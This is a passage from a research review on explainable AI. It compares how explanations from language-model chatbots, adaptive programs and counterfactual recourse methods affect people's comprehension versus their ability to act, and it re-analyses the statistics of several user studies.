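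The model by Buschmeier and colleagues suggests that facts alone will raise scores on the factual questions more than on the scenarios. If they do, the researchers can use the worked example to check whether the gap is a real divergence. If scenario scores rise among people who saw the example, the scenarios can register an improvement, and the facts alone did not produce one of that size. If scenario scores stay flat in all three groups, the example may have been useless or the scenarios may be a poor test, so the researchers could not claim a divergence.

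## Experiments that tested comprehension and enabledness together

Existing experiments are smaller than the one just described and leave parts of the loan table empty. Fichtel et al. and Terfloth et al. scored comprehension and enabledness separately, but neither asked people how able they felt to act.

Three other studies measured something close to both comprehension and enabledness. *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026) reports a test of a program that explains the board game Quarto and adapts to its user. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) had people predict what an AI model would do. In *Improving HRI through robot architecture transparency*, Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues (2021) compared what people knew about a robot's control system with how successfully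 they worked with the robot.

| Study | What people learned about | Cells that the main results fill |
|---|---|---|
| Fichtel and colleagues | Quarto, sleep or black holes | Tested comprehension, self-rated comprehension, tested enabledness |
| Terfloth and colleagues | Quarto | Tested comprehension, tested enabledness |
| *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* | Quarto | Tested comprehension and tested enabledness (without separate scores), self-rated comprehension |
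| Mindlin and colleagues | A model that predicts income | Tested enabledness (by the researchers' definition), self-rated comprehension |
| Hindemith and colleagues | A robot's control system | Tested comprehension, tested enabledness |

### Explainers that adapt to the listener

Fichtel and colleagues tested whether a language model explains better when its prompt tells it to check what a person has understood and adjust what it says next. Each participant chatted for up to 15 minutes with Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from 2024. For about half of them, the prompt only told the model to act as the explainer. For the others, it also described how to explain co-constructively, by asking questions to find gaps in the person's knowledge and fitting the explanation to the answers. The results cover 277 people, with 45 to 47 for each combination of topic and prompt.

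People rated their own comprehension much higher after the chat with either prompt. The average rose from about 2.4 to 3.7 out of 5 with the plain prompt and from 2.5 to 3.8 with the co-constructive one. The true rise is probably somewhat smaller, because the questionnaire changed. The sleep version had seven items before the chat but only five afterwards, and the two dropped items were about earlier learning, on which newcomers presumably rate themselves low. But even if everyone had given those two items the lowest possible rating, a starting average of 2.4 would have been only 3.0 on the other five, so more than half of the rise would remain.

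The next table shows the scores after the chat.

| Topic | Prompt | Self-rated comprehension (1 to 5) | Tested comprehension | Tested enabledness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarto | Plain | 3.8 | 73.3% | 59.6% |
| Quarto | Co-constructive | 4.0 | 73.9% | 66.1% |
| Sleep | Plain | 3.9 | 75.7% | 65.1% |
| Sleep | Co-constructive | 3.8 | 74.5% | 68.7% |
| Black holes | Plain | 3.5 | 76.2% | 76.4% |
| Black holes | Co-constructive | 3.7 | 75.2% | 73.6% |
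| All | Plain | 3.7 | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| All | Co-constructive | 3.8 | 74.6% | 69.5% |

Neither test showed a significant difference between the prompts, for any topic or overall. Participants did notice a difference in the model's behaviour, which they rated as more co-constructive with the co-constructive prompt (4.1 out of 5, against 3.7). But the differences in these ratings did not match the differences in test scores. The rating difference was largest for black holes (4.2 against 3.6), where enabledness was slightly lower with the co-constructive prompt, and smallest for Quarto (4.0 against 3.8), where enabledness was 6.5 points higher.

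These results don't establish that the prompts were equally good. By this report's calculation from the published averages, the co-constructive prompt changed comprehension by −0.03 standard deviations and enabledness by 0.11. The 90% ranges run from −0.23 to 0.17 and from −0.09 to 0.31, so they don't rule out an effect of −0.20 on comprehension or 0.20 on enabledness. The difference between the two effects is 0.14, which is about as large as its standard error if the measures correlate at 0.3. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the prompt affected the two measures differently, and only moderate evidence that it had no effect on either.

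Fichtel's team suspects that the co-constructive prompt helped some people, even though the averages don't show it. With that prompt, more people had very high or very low comprehension scores and fewer scored in the middle, and the team saw a similar trend for enabledness. The published standard deviations offer little support for this pattern. For comprehension, they were 16.6 and 15.6 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For enabledness, the standard deviation was smaller with the co-constructive prompt (21.9 against 23.8).

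A more likely reason for the flat scores is that the second prompt made the model ask more questions but didn't make it much better at adapting. The model tested people's prior knowledge more often, and its replies averaged 12 sentences instead of 18. People sent about one more message per chat. But when they signalled that they hadn't understood, which happened in 14 chats, the explanations that followed were not reliably simpler. A standard index of reading difficulty fell by about 15% for sleep and 14% for black holes, but rose by 38% for Quarto. A newer model might adapt better.

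The table also shows higher scores for comprehension than for enabledness on Quarto and sleep, but most of the gap for sleep comes from guessing rather than from knowledge people couldn't use. Blind guessing gives 50% on the comprehension statements but only 30% on the enabledness questions, which have three or four options each. After correction for guessing, the comprehension and enabledness scores for sleep are 51% and 50% with the plain prompt, and 49% and 55% with the co-constructive prompt.

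The sleep questions are also a doubtful test of enabledness. One is a factual question about the order of the sleep stages. Another takes some skill, because participants have to identify the stage that a coloured segment represents on a graph of a night's sleep. But none of the five questions requires a decision, such as when to set an alarm. Quarto is a better subject for testing enabledness because players have to choose moves.

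The program in *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* adapts more systematically than a prompted chatbot. It explains Quarto in short statements, and the user can respond by clicking a smiley or typing. The researchers divided 199 people equally among three versions:

- The non-adaptive version gave each piece of information once, in 80 turns, and people could not respond.
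- The knowledge-adaptive version kept track of what each person seemed to know.
- The fully adaptive version also estimated how familiar people were with games, how much mental effort they were making, how attentive they were and how willing to take part. It used these estimates to decide, for example, whether to repeat a point or rephrase it.

Both adaptive versions took nearly 150 turns on average. Afterwards, everyone answered a version of the Quarto questionnaire, with factual questions and game situations. People who used the fully adaptive version did better than those who used the non-adaptive one on both "general understanding" (*p* = 0.028) and "deep understanding" (*p* = 0.036). With about 66 people per group, these results correspond to effects of roughly 0.46 and 0.44 standard deviations.

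The general and deep scores rose together, but this is weak evidence that knowledge and ability also increased together. The researchers don't report results for the factual questions and the game situations separately. If the two scores share some questions, they would tend to rise together anyway.

The researchers also conclude that modeling more than a person's knowledge helps, because only the fully adaptive version did significantly better than the non-adaptive one. But that conclusion requires the fully adaptive version to do significantly better than the knowledge-adaptive one, and it did not. The knowledge-adaptive version also had effects of about 0.32 and 0.31.

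This comparison also helps explain why Fichtel's team found so little effect. Everyone in their experiment could ask questions and say when they were lost, whereas users of the non-adaptive Quarto program could only read. Neither team found a significant difference in test scores between two explainers that both responded to people. Letting people respond at all may matter more than how well the explainer uses their responses. But the adaptive Quarto explanations were also much longer, and the extra turns alone could have produced the gain.

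Self-rated understanding did not differ significantly among the three versions of the Quarto program, but users of both adaptive versions rated their control over the explanation about one standard deviation higher than users of the non-adaptive version did. Users of the non-adaptive version had no such control, so their low ratings were accurate. Control over the explanation is different from perceived enabledness, because a person could feel fully in control of the explanation and still have no idea which piece to give an opponent.

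### Connecting rules with strategy

Terfloth and colleagues varied how much the explainer said about the architecture of Quarto (pieces, board and rules) and how much about its relevance (goals and tactics). Five student assistants explained the game face to face, with no board or pieces on the table. The 104 participants thought the assistants were fellow participants. The assistants had to explain Quarto in their own words so that the other person could win, and each assistant gave all three kinds of explanation.

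| Explanation | People | Average length | Share about architecture | Share about relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture-focused | 36 | 4.4 minutes | 72% | 6% |
| Relevance-focused | 35 | 8.6 minutes | 26% | 57% |
| Integrated | 33 | 7.6 minutes | 44% | 39% |

In the integrated explanations, the assistants also had to explain how the rules make particular strategies possible. For example, they might point out that you should check for nearly complete rows before choosing a piece, because your opponent will place it.

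The researchers expected architecture to help mainly with comprehension, relevance to help mainly with enabledness, and integrated explanations to do best on both. The first two predictions failed, because people who had heard mostly about rules did about as well on both tests as people who had heard mostly about strategy. With about 35 people in each group, the experiment would have missed a difference of 0.4 standard deviations more than half the time, so the researchers overstate this result when they call the groups equivalent.

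For the third prediction, the researchers combined the two focused groups and compared them with the integrated group.

| Measure | Advantage of integrated explanations (standard deviations) | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Tested comprehension | 0.20 | 0.349 |
| Tested enabledness | 0.46 | 0.030 |

The researchers conclude that integration specifically improves people's ability to apply what they have understood. That would be a clear divergence between comprehension and enabledness, but even the gain in enabledness is uncertain. The difference across all three groups was not significant (*p* = 0.087). In pairwise comparisons, the integrated group did not score significantly higher than the architecture group (*p* = 0.156), or than the relevance group after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.064).

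The result also depends on excluding two people who failed the attention check. With them included, *p* rises to 0.111. Excluding them was reasonable, and Terfloth's team reports both analyses, but the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

People who heard an integrated explanation listened for about three minutes longer than the architecture group, which could explain why they did better than that group. But longer explanations can't be why they also did better than the relevance group, which heard the longest ones.

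### Did integration help enabledness more than comprehension?

Even if the gain in enabledness is real, the two measures diverge only if that gain was larger than the gain in comprehension. Terfloth and colleagues do not report a test of that difference. The figures below were calculated for this report from their published results.

With 71 people in the combined group and 33 in the integrated one, each effect has a standard error of about 0.21. The researchers don't give the correlation between the two tests. A value of 0.3 is a reasonable assumption, since even the two halves of the comprehension test correlated at only 0.35. The gap between the effects is 0.46 − 0.20 = 0.26, so

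*z* = 0.26 / (0.21 × √(2 × (1 − 0.3))) ≈ 1.0

That is well short of the 1.96 needed for significance. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.23 to 0.75, so integration may even have helped comprehension more than enabledness.

A higher correlation would make the test more sensitive.

| Assumed correlation between the tests | *z* for a gap of 0.26 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 |
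| 0.56 | 1.3 |
| 0.80 | about 1.96 |

The gap becomes significant only if the correlation is close to 0.80. But the reliabilities of the two tests limit their correlation to about 0.56, and if they reached that limit, there would be no separate ability for integration to improve. (Cronbach's alpha can underestimate reliability when questions are varied, so the limit may be somewhat higher than 0.56, but probably not high enough to matter.)

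Unreliable scores did not produce the gap, because the less reliable test showed the larger effect. Adjusting for reliability raises the effects to about 0.25 for comprehension and 0.66 for enabledness, but it also makes both estimates less certain, so *z* rises only to about 1.2.

A ceiling effect is a more plausible explanation, because the comprehension statements were easy and left little room for integration to show a benefit. The 90% range for the effect on comprehension is −0.15 to 0.55, which includes gains larger than the one measured for enabledness.

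Among the Quarto participants in the experiment by Fichtel and colleagues, the co-constructive prompt raised comprehension by 0.03 standard deviations and enabledness by 0.30, a gap of 0.27. Averaging this gap with the earlier one gives a *z* of about 1.5, which is still not significant. Even that value overstates the evidence, because Quarto had the largest gap of the three topics and the two experiments changed different things about the explanation.

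The similar gaps are still a good reason to try again with more people. If the true gap is 0.26 and the tests correlate at 0.3, an experiment would need about 325 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is more than six times as many participants as Terfloth's team had.

### Why connecting rules and strategy might help people act

Terfloth and colleagues suggest that either kind of focused explanation contains enough facts for people to answer knowledge questions, and that listeners can often work out one side from the other. To decide which piece to hand over in a game situation, a player also has to combine a rule (the opponent places it) with a goal (don't let the opponent complete a row). The integrated explanations already included connections of this kind, while listeners who heard a focused explanation had to make them on their own during the test.

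This fits research on inert knowledge, in which people have the right facts but not in a form they can use. The researchers also cite a study of programming students. Successful students linked what the code does to the problem it is meant to solve, while struggling students focused on the details of the code.

Terfloth's team had not predicted this pattern and devised the account after seeing the results. Their further analyses don't support it. If connections help, people might score higher when the conversation switches between architecture and relevance more often, but the researchers found no significant link between the number of switches and either score. Within the integrated group, how much of the opening was about architecture also made no detectable difference.

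The researchers reply that the quality of the connections matters, not how often the topic changes. That may be right, since an explainer can switch from rules to tactics without relating them. But the analysis could hardly detect connections, because the coders classified speech in very short units. Only 0.2% of the explainers' units in the integrated group counted as both architecture and relevance. The experiment therefore did not measure the quality of the connections, which is supposed to have made the difference.

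A simpler explanation is that the integrated group heard enough about both subjects. Judging by the lengths and shares in the table, they heard about three minutes on architecture, roughly as much as the architecture group, and nearly three minutes on relevance. The architecture group heard almost nothing about tactics, and the relevance group heard less about the rules. A fourth group could separate the two explanations. It would hear the same rules and tactics as the integrated group, one after the other, without any remarks on how they are connected. If this group did just as well on the game situations, covering both subjects would be enough.

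In cases like the loan example, if coverage is enough, the bank can send Anna's list and Ben's sentence together. If people need the connections spelled out, the notice would also have to explain how the two relate, for instance that income counted most against the applicant, so raising it to £45,000 would be enough without changing the other factors.

### Learning by asking and by building

In the experiments described so far, participants received explanations of a game or a natural process. Mindlin and colleagues instead explained an AI model that used details such as age and occupation to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They collected their data in 2023, and their "dialogue" was a fixed list of questions to click on, so the study is weak evidence about today's chatbots. It is useful mainly for its method of measuring understanding.

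Participants first classified a set of people by intuition. They then studied altered versions of these cases, along with the model's predictions and explanations of them. One group got all the explanations at once in a written report. The other chose from questions such as which attributes had the biggest impact, or what changes would alter the prediction. At the end, everyone saw the original cases again and predicted how the model would classify them.

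The two groups did about equally well at the start, but the group that could choose questions made better predictions at the end (*p* = 0.004). If we pair each person from one group with each person from the other, the one who chose questions did better in about 65% of the pairs, counting ties as half. (The published *p* fits a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.008.)

Mindlin's team treats the final score as a measure of deep enabledness, because it reflects how well people can apply what they have learned about the model. Prediction is closer to use than reciting a list of factors, but it doesn't involve deciding on an action. Anna might correctly predict that the bank will refuse her again without knowing what to do about it. The word "deep" is also questionable, because these participants had just studied close variants of the test cases and did not face a new setting.

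The study did not score comprehension separately, but the researchers used a kind of comprehension check to select participants. They added a meaningless attribute called "work-life balance", which the explanations always presented as the least important, and excluded anyone who later gave it as a reason for a prediction. This and other filters reduced the sample from 200 to 107. The researchers meant the rule to catch people who weren't paying attention, but it would also remove attentive people who had misunderstood the explanations. The results therefore apply to people who had already grasped at least one fact about the model, and they can't show whether people who hadn't grasped it would have predicted well.

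People who could choose their questions became better at the task, but neither self-rated understanding nor confidence in the final predictions differed significantly between the groups. If predicting counts as an ability, confidence in one's predictions is close to perceived enabledness, so this study partly fills the cell that the first two experiments left empty.

Their opinions of the explanations were also a poor guide. Questions about what would happen if a single attribute changed were more common among the 15 people who improved most than among the 15 who improved least. Yet both groups rated explanations that answered these questions as the least useful type. With so few people, and no random assignment to questions, it's impossible to tell whether those questions caused the improvement or quicker learners tended to ask them.

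People in the experiment by Hindemith and colleagues could build part of the system they were learning about. The researchers designed a deliberately simple control system for a robot. It turns camera images and other raw data into plain facts, such as whether a person is visible. Each of the robot's behaviours starts only when certain facts hold. The robot carries out one behaviour at a time, so a user can trace a mistake to its cause.

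In an online simulation, the researchers tried two ways of teaching this system to people without a background in computer science. One was a live display of what was happening inside the robot, and the other was a visual programming tool with which people put together the robot's behaviours themselves. Programming improved people's knowledge of the system, and people who knew more about it were significantly better at reaching the goal of the interaction.

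Here comprehension and enabledness varied together, and enabledness was measured by actual success in a simulated task. The first finding also fits the idea that practice can deepen comprehension, since programming a robot is a form of practice.

The second finding doesn't prove that knowledge caused the success. Researchers can decide who gets the programming tool but not who ends up knowing more, and people who are good with computers may learn the system faster and also handle the robot better. Still, knowledge could plausibly have helped. Hindemith's team argues that knowing what a robot is for is enough while everything goes well, but that users need to know how it works when something goes wrong. A person who knows that the robot responds only when it detects someone can step into view of the camera, while another user may keep repeating the same command. Quarto has no malfunctions,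 which may be one reason knowing more about its architecture gave players no measurable advantage in the experiment by Terfloth and colleagues.

Wrong beliefs may also make it harder for people to act. The robot researchers found signs that people who thought of the robot as humanlike were less successful with it. People act on expectations they formed with other people, and a robot that relies on sensor values may not respond to that behaviour.

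## Explanations that tell people what to change

Most explanations in these experiments described how something works and left people to decide what to do. Ben's sentence instead gives him a target of £45,000 but reveals little about the bank's model. Counterfactual explanations like this one should be the most likely kind to make people more able to act without teaching them much.

*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) points out that institutions, such as lenders, resist making their algorithms transparent because they worry that applicants will game the system. Researchers who work on algorithmic recourse (advice on how to reverse an automated decision) therefore usually assume that the advice must help with one case without revealing the whole decision logic.

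### How software chooses the advice

Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, describe recourse as a search for the action *A* with

the lowest cost(*A*), such that *h*(*x*′) ≠ *h*(*x*), *A* is feasible and *x*′ is plausible

Here *x* is the applicant's file, *x*′ is the file after the action, and *h* is the model's decision. An action is feasible if people can carry it out, so reducing one's age is not feasible. A file is plausible if it resembles those of real applicants. The cost is a proxy for effort, and researchers often measure it simply as the distance between the old and new values.

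Suppose Ben would get the loan if he were ten years older, earned £15,000 more, or repaid both of his existing loans and earned £8,000 more. The software drops the first option because Ben can't change his age. It scores the other two using somebody's guess about what is hard for him, then shows him the one with the lower score. If every £1,000 of extra income counts as 1 point and every loan repaid counts as 5, the second option scores 15 and the third scores 18, so Ben sees the second. If repaying a loan counts as only 3 points, the third option scores 14 and Ben sees that one instead.

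Good advice also depends on whether the software accounts for one change causing another. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) proposed moving from counterfactual explanations to interventions. The software picks an action and works out all its effects, instead of describing a different file. Suppose the bank adds half of Ben's savings to his income and requires a total of £46,000. Ben has £2,000 in savings, so if they stay the same, he needs to earn £45,000. But if he would save 20p of every extra pound, a rise of £13,640 is enough, and the £45,000 in his explanation is £1,360 too high. Side effects can also make advice fail, as when a better-paid job resets his length of employment.

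Most methods assume that the model stays the same. If Ben takes a year to raise his income and the bank retrains its model during that time, £45,000 may no longer be enough. His own circumstances may change too. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) uses simulated data with trends over time to compare how often advice from different methods still works later. Some of these methods add a safety margin, and one takes time into account. A questionnaire on the day of the refusal can't detect this problem, because Ben could pass every comprehension test and feel fully able to act, then follow the advice and be refused again.

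### Feeding aliens with and without advice

Experiments can test whether such advice also teaches people something. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023) built a game for this purpose in *Let's go to the Alien Zoo*, and set it on an invented planet so that nobody would have useful prior knowledge. Players feed a pack of aliens called shubs by choosing amounts of five plants, and a model determines whether the pack grows or shrinks. In the first experiment, plant 2 made the pack grow, but only if the amount of plant 4 was 1 or 2 and the amount of plant 5 was at least 4. The second experiment dropped the condition about plant 5.

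Every player made 12 feeding decisions and saw a summary after every two. About half the players also saw counterfactuals, which showed a choice that would have worked better. Afterwards, players said which plants mattered and which didn't, and rated the feedback. In this report's terms, pack size is a measure of tested enabledness, and the questions about plants are a measure of tested comprehension.

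Players who saw counterfactuals built larger packs in both experiments. In the first, no player without counterfactuals ended with more than two shubs, the smallest possible pack. The table shows the average questionnaire results.

| | Experiment 1 (39 people): summary only | Experiment 1: with counterfactuals | Experiment 2 (43 people): summary only | Experiment 2: with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
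| Correct judgements on which plants matter | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Correct judgements on which plants don't | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Rating: feedback was helpful | 1.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Rating: feedback was usable | 1.2 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.6 |

In the first experiment, all the measures rose together. In the second, they appear to diverge, because counterfactuals improved performance and ratings but made no significant difference to knowledge (*p* = 0.554 and 0.860).

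That reading is too simple, because all the players who saw counterfactuals knew that plant 2, the most important one, mattered, compared with 57% of those without them. The score hides this gain because it gives every plant equal weight, and Kuhl and colleagues warn that it may not be sensitive enough. The experiment was also small. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in judgements on which plants matter runs from about −0.5 to 0.8, so a substantial gain is still possible.

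Pack size also has a weakness as a measure. A counterfactual shows a complete choice of plants, so a player can enter that choice next time and the pack will grow even if the player has no idea why. To find out what players had learned to do, the researchers would have had to remove the counterfactuals and change the situation, for example by making plant 2 scarce.

### Two ways of generating counterfactuals

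*The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) compares two methods in an adapted version of the game. Both let players limit the range of each plant. Diverse Counterfactual Explanation (DiCE) looks for suggestions that are close to the player's choice but different from one another. User Feedback-based Counterfactual Explanation (UFCE) looks for the nearest solution within the player's ranges and changes one, two or three plants.

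Players had to put together a healthy diet on each of three planets with a limited budget. A help button offering suggestions appeared only after a failed attempt. The researchers analysed data from 70 of the 101 participants: 20 with UFCE, 26 with DiCE and 24 with no explanations.

Both groups that received counterfactuals scored higher on the task than the group that received no explanation, and they were better at identifying which plants mattered. Counterfactuals therefore improved both comprehension and enabledness. The differences between the two counterfactual methods were less consistent.

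| Measure | UFCE | DiCE | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | Higher | Lower | 0.022 |
| Knowing which plants matter | About equal | About equal | 1 |
| "I did not understand the suggestions" (shortened) | 2.26 | 2.70 | 0.167 |
| Learned from the suggestions how to select a good diet | 3.85 | 3.39 | 0.038 |
| The suggestions are satisfying | 3.78 | 3.41 | 0.132 |
| Did not use the suggestions | 2.25 | 2.83 | 0.026 |
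| Confident in the suggestions | 3.95 | 3.57 | 0.040 |

The first two rows are the most likely to show a real divergence between tests, since UFCE players did better without knowing more about which plants mattered. The published test statistics for the two differences are 2.68 and 0.46. The gap between them is significant only if the correlation between the tests is above about 0.36, and Suffian and colleagues don't report that correlation.

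Even if the gap is real, UFCE may have given players better suggestions to copy, since the button was available during the tasks that counted. DiCE players more often changed plants 1 and 3, which had no effect, and a method that aims for variety may suggest such changes. The knowledge test covered which plants mattered but not how much of each to use, so UFCE players may have known more about amounts than the test could show.

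The ratings provide no separate evidence that comprehension and perceived enabledness diverge. The item about having learned to select a good diet, which Suffian and colleagues treat as a measure of actionability, comes close to measuring perceived enabledness. UFCE scored significantly higher on that item. It also scored higher on the item about understanding, though not significantly, and the difference between the two effects is well within what chance would produce.

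The researchers also conclude that UFCE improves satisfaction and trust, a stronger claim than their results support. The satisfaction item showed no significant difference, and trust in the system's predictions was about equal in all three groups. UFCE did better on two of the five items about trusting the suggestions. The researchers compared UFCE with DiCE on 16 survey items and found four significant differences. Chance alone would produce about one, and none of the four would remain significant after a strict correction for that many comparisons. The four include the result on reliance, that UFCE players were less likely to say they had ignored the suggestions.

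### A chatbot that turns counterfactuals into steps

A counterfactual that names only a target leaves people to work out how to reach it. Bhattacharya and colleagues built a chatbot to help people at risk of heart disease with this. It used DiCE to find changes that would lower a patient's predicted risk, considering only factors patients can alter, such as body mass index. The researchers also recommend rules that block absurd suggestions, such as advising an overweight young patient to exercise less. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, then presented the changes as recommendations with reasons and offered alternatives if a user found one impractical. Charts compared the patient's values with those of people at low risk. Unlike Ben's sentence, these "agent-augmented counterfactuals" therefore included an explanation as well as advice.

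The researchers recruited 34 adults, mostly from online heart disease groups and a local Pilates studio. Their average age was 28. Fourteen were novices with little or no experience of chatbots, and 20 were "informed" users who had used them before but had no technical knowledge of AI. Playing the role of patients, they completed three tasks with the chatbot's help:

- 28 people (82%) correctly identified what had led to a predicted risk.
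- 32 people (94%) found a way to lower it.
- 30 people (88%) worked out what a particular change would do.

The first task is close to tested comprehension and the second to tested enabledness. More people succeeded at the second, as one would expect from advice on what to change, but only four more. Even if those four were the only people whose results differed between the tasks, *p* would be 0.125.

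Bhattacharya and colleagues combined the three tasks into an "objective" score for perceived actionability. That label is confusing because the score is based on what people did and includes a question about reasons. They used separate ratings to measure people's own views of actionability, understandability and trust, then compared the two groups. The percentages in the next table come from the published test statistics and are based on pairs of one informed user and one novice, with ties counted as half.

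| Measure | Informed user scores higher | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Task score | 78% | 0.006 |
| Perceived actionability | 67% | 0.087 |
| Perceived understandability | 69% | 0.064 |
| Trust in the agent | 45% | 0.586 |

Only the difference in task scores is significant. Trust didn't follow the same pattern as the other measures, and people's written comments and usage records may explain why. Novices rarely asked follow-up questions, and only 29% used the charts to check the recommendations, compared with 65% of informed users. Some informed users mentioned mistakes chatbots had made with medical advice.

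All these results compare two kinds of users of the same tool. The experiment had no comparison group that received plain counterfactuals or no explanation, so it can't show that the chatbot raised actionability, understandability or trust. The researchers' claim that it improved actionable recommendations rests mainly on high success rates and favourable comments. They recommend a larger study that compares augmented and plain counterfactuals.

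### A definition of understanding that includes ability

Bhattacharya and colleagues define understandability as people's confidence that they comprehend the reasons for the recommendations, know how to apply them and can predict their effects. Knowing how to apply advice is part of enabledness, so the similar results for actionability and understandability do not show that feeling informed and feeling able go together.

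Suppose an understandability rating gives equal weight to these three parts, and that the parts are independent and vary equally. The rating would still correlate with each part at 1/√3, or about 0.58. Ratings of understandability and actionability would then be correlated even if people's feeling that they could apply the advice were unrelated to their feeling that they understood the reasons. An explanation that raised only confidence in applying the advice by one point would raise average understandability by a third of a point, which a reader might mistake for a gain in comprehension.

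The overlap makes agreement between the two ratings hard to interpret, but a divergence would be more convincing than usual, because the overlap makes the ratings more similar. Researchers could avoid the problem if they separately report the item on applying the advice, or count it towards actionability.

### When a list of reasons works better

An explanation that names one action can also make people less able to plan. Upadhyay and colleagues had people act as career counsellors for students whose internship applications had been rejected. Each rejection letter contained an explanation, and the counsellors chose courses for the student to take before reapplying, aiming to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible. The algorithm that produced the explanations did not take the course timetable into account, so the recommended courses fit the timetable in some cases, while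 in others following the recommendation caused delays.

In the first experiment, some people got a counterfactual and others got "reason codes", a short list of the most influential factors, like Anna's. Success rates were comparable, but when the timetable conflicted with the advice, the counterfactual group's plans took longer. In a second experiment, adding each factor's relative weight to the list made no significant difference. In a third, people given two counterfactuals got more acceptances than people given the list, but their plans still took longer when the timetable was unfavourable.

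People's comments suggest a reason. Those given counterfactuals mostly concentrated on getting the student accepted, while those given lists of factors more often considered speed as well. Having a target seems to narrow people's attention to reaching it. Upadhyay and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who can't work more shifts because of childcare. If she is advised only to earn $10,000 more, she won't learn that she could instead use less of her credit limit, for example by paying for some purchases with a debit card.

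Yet in all three experiments people liked reason codes least. A researcher who asked only about preferences would have rejected them, even though they led to the fastest plans in the difficult cases. People may well prefer a counterfactual because it makes the next step look clear, although preference is not the same as perceived enabledness.

The results of these experiments are the opposite of what is usually expected for Anna and Ben. A list of reasons can help people act when they have to fit the advice to circumstances the software has no data on. However, the participants were planning for somebody else, and applicants who know their own constraints might look harder for alternatives.

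### What decides whether the advice helps

No study from 2025 or 2026 has clearly shown that recourse advice makes people feel more able to act without also improving their comprehension, or the reverse. The results do indicate which conditions matter, starting with whether the person can carry out the advice.

Software usually applies the same limits to everyone, so it may treat income as something Ben can change even if he can't. Budde and colleagues simulated what happens when applicants rule out features for themselves. A method that searched each case separately and accepted only plausible files found advice that worked for 96% of applicants when all features could change, but for only 64% when the researchers ruled out features at random for each applicant. Under the same limits, a faster method still reversed 96% of decisions, but the share of resulting files that were plausible fell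 from 89% to 60%. Real people's limits aren't random, so the exact figures don't apply to them. Even so, software that reported its results accurately would have to tell some applicants that it can't find anything they could do. Their perceived enabledness should fall, even though the explanation succeeded.

*Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) reports that people's acceptance of advice was unrelated to the distance between the current file and the recommended one. Their willingness to act was highest for the smallest change but otherwise stayed constant. Researchers therefore can't use the software's distance score in place of asking people what they can do.

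Asking people for their preferences before suggesting changes may help. Budde and colleagues cite an experiment in which people benefited more from ruling out changes or setting limits than from ranking their priorities. Setting limits reduced frustration, while ranking took more mental effort. But people may also respond well simply because they were asked. In another experiment they cite, being able to state preferences increased satisfaction, but advice that followed those preferences didn't consistently get better reactions. A study of perceived enabledness would therefore need a comparison group whose preferences the software collects but ignores. Otherwise, satisfaction from being consulted could be mistaken for a gain in enabledness.

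Reasons matter partly because people judge advice in light of the decision behind it. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2026), in *AIの判定に対する初期の受容態度がアルゴリズミック・リコースにおけるユーザ認識に及ぼす影響*, asked 534 people to imagine applying for a car loan. Those who rejected the AI's decision before seeing any advice later found the advice less reasonable and less actionable. Some became more favourable when they saw the advice as explaining the lender's criteria or offering a realistic plan, though this finding comes from participants' comments and is only suggestive. The link between rejecting the decision and finding the advice less actionable means that a low actionability rating may reflect disagreement with the refusal, so researchers should record people's view of the decision before giving the explanation.

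How much the reasons add probably depends on whether the person can change the feature. If Ben can get a better-paid job without side effects that count against him, the £45,000 figure is enough for him to act on. Learning how the model works would then raise his comprehension but barely raise his ability to act, so the two are most likely to diverge in this case. If he can't raise his income, the figure is useless to him, and any gain in ability has to come through comprehension. He needs to know what other features the model uses and whether, for example, a longer credit history would also be enough. An experiment could test this by giving all participants the same counterfactual, adding reasons for half of them, and varying whether the applicant in the scenario can change the feature it names.

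## When felt ability and actual performance disagree

People who feel able to act after an explanation tend to perform somewhat better than people who don't. But an explanation can improve performance without making people feel more able, or raise their confidence without improving performance. Few researchers have asked people directly how able they feel. Most have asked about satisfaction, trust or confidence in an answer, and some of these ratings are much closer to perceived enabledness than others.

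### Better performance without a stronger feeling

A placebic explanation sounds like an explanation but tells people nothing new. If a useful explanation beats a placebic one, the gain must come from its content, not from the presence of an explanation.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, used this comparison to teach two chess tactics. One was the fork, in which a single piece attacks two others at once. Online workers solved up to ten practice puzzles, and after a wrong move the program showed them the best one. One group got nothing more. Another got placebic explanations such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got actionable ones such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then tried up to five test puzzles without help. The researchers scored each puzzle by

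score = 1 / √(moves × seconds)

The actionable group averaged 0.129 on the test, the group without explanations 0.110 and the placebic group 0.102. For a puzzle solved in the minimum of two moves, these scores correspond to about 30, 41 and 48 seconds. Only the difference between the actionable and placebic groups was significant.

The researchers dropped 163 of the 371 test attempts because people hadn't finished, had taken over five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. In every group, 56% to 57% of attempts remained. Actionable explanations therefore seem to have made people more efficient on the puzzles they solved, without helping them solve more. The remaining 208 attempts came from only 70 people, so the result is less certain than it looks if the analysis treated each attempt as independent.

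In the pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, 189 people chose the ages at which imaginary Americans should start claiming their pensions, in ten practice scenarios and ten test scenarios. A placebic explanation might be only that claiming at 70 pays the most in the long run. The reason given in the actionable version was that this person will live long, so claiming later will raise the monthly payments. On the test, the actionable group missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, the group without explanations by 2.87 and the placebic group by 3.05.

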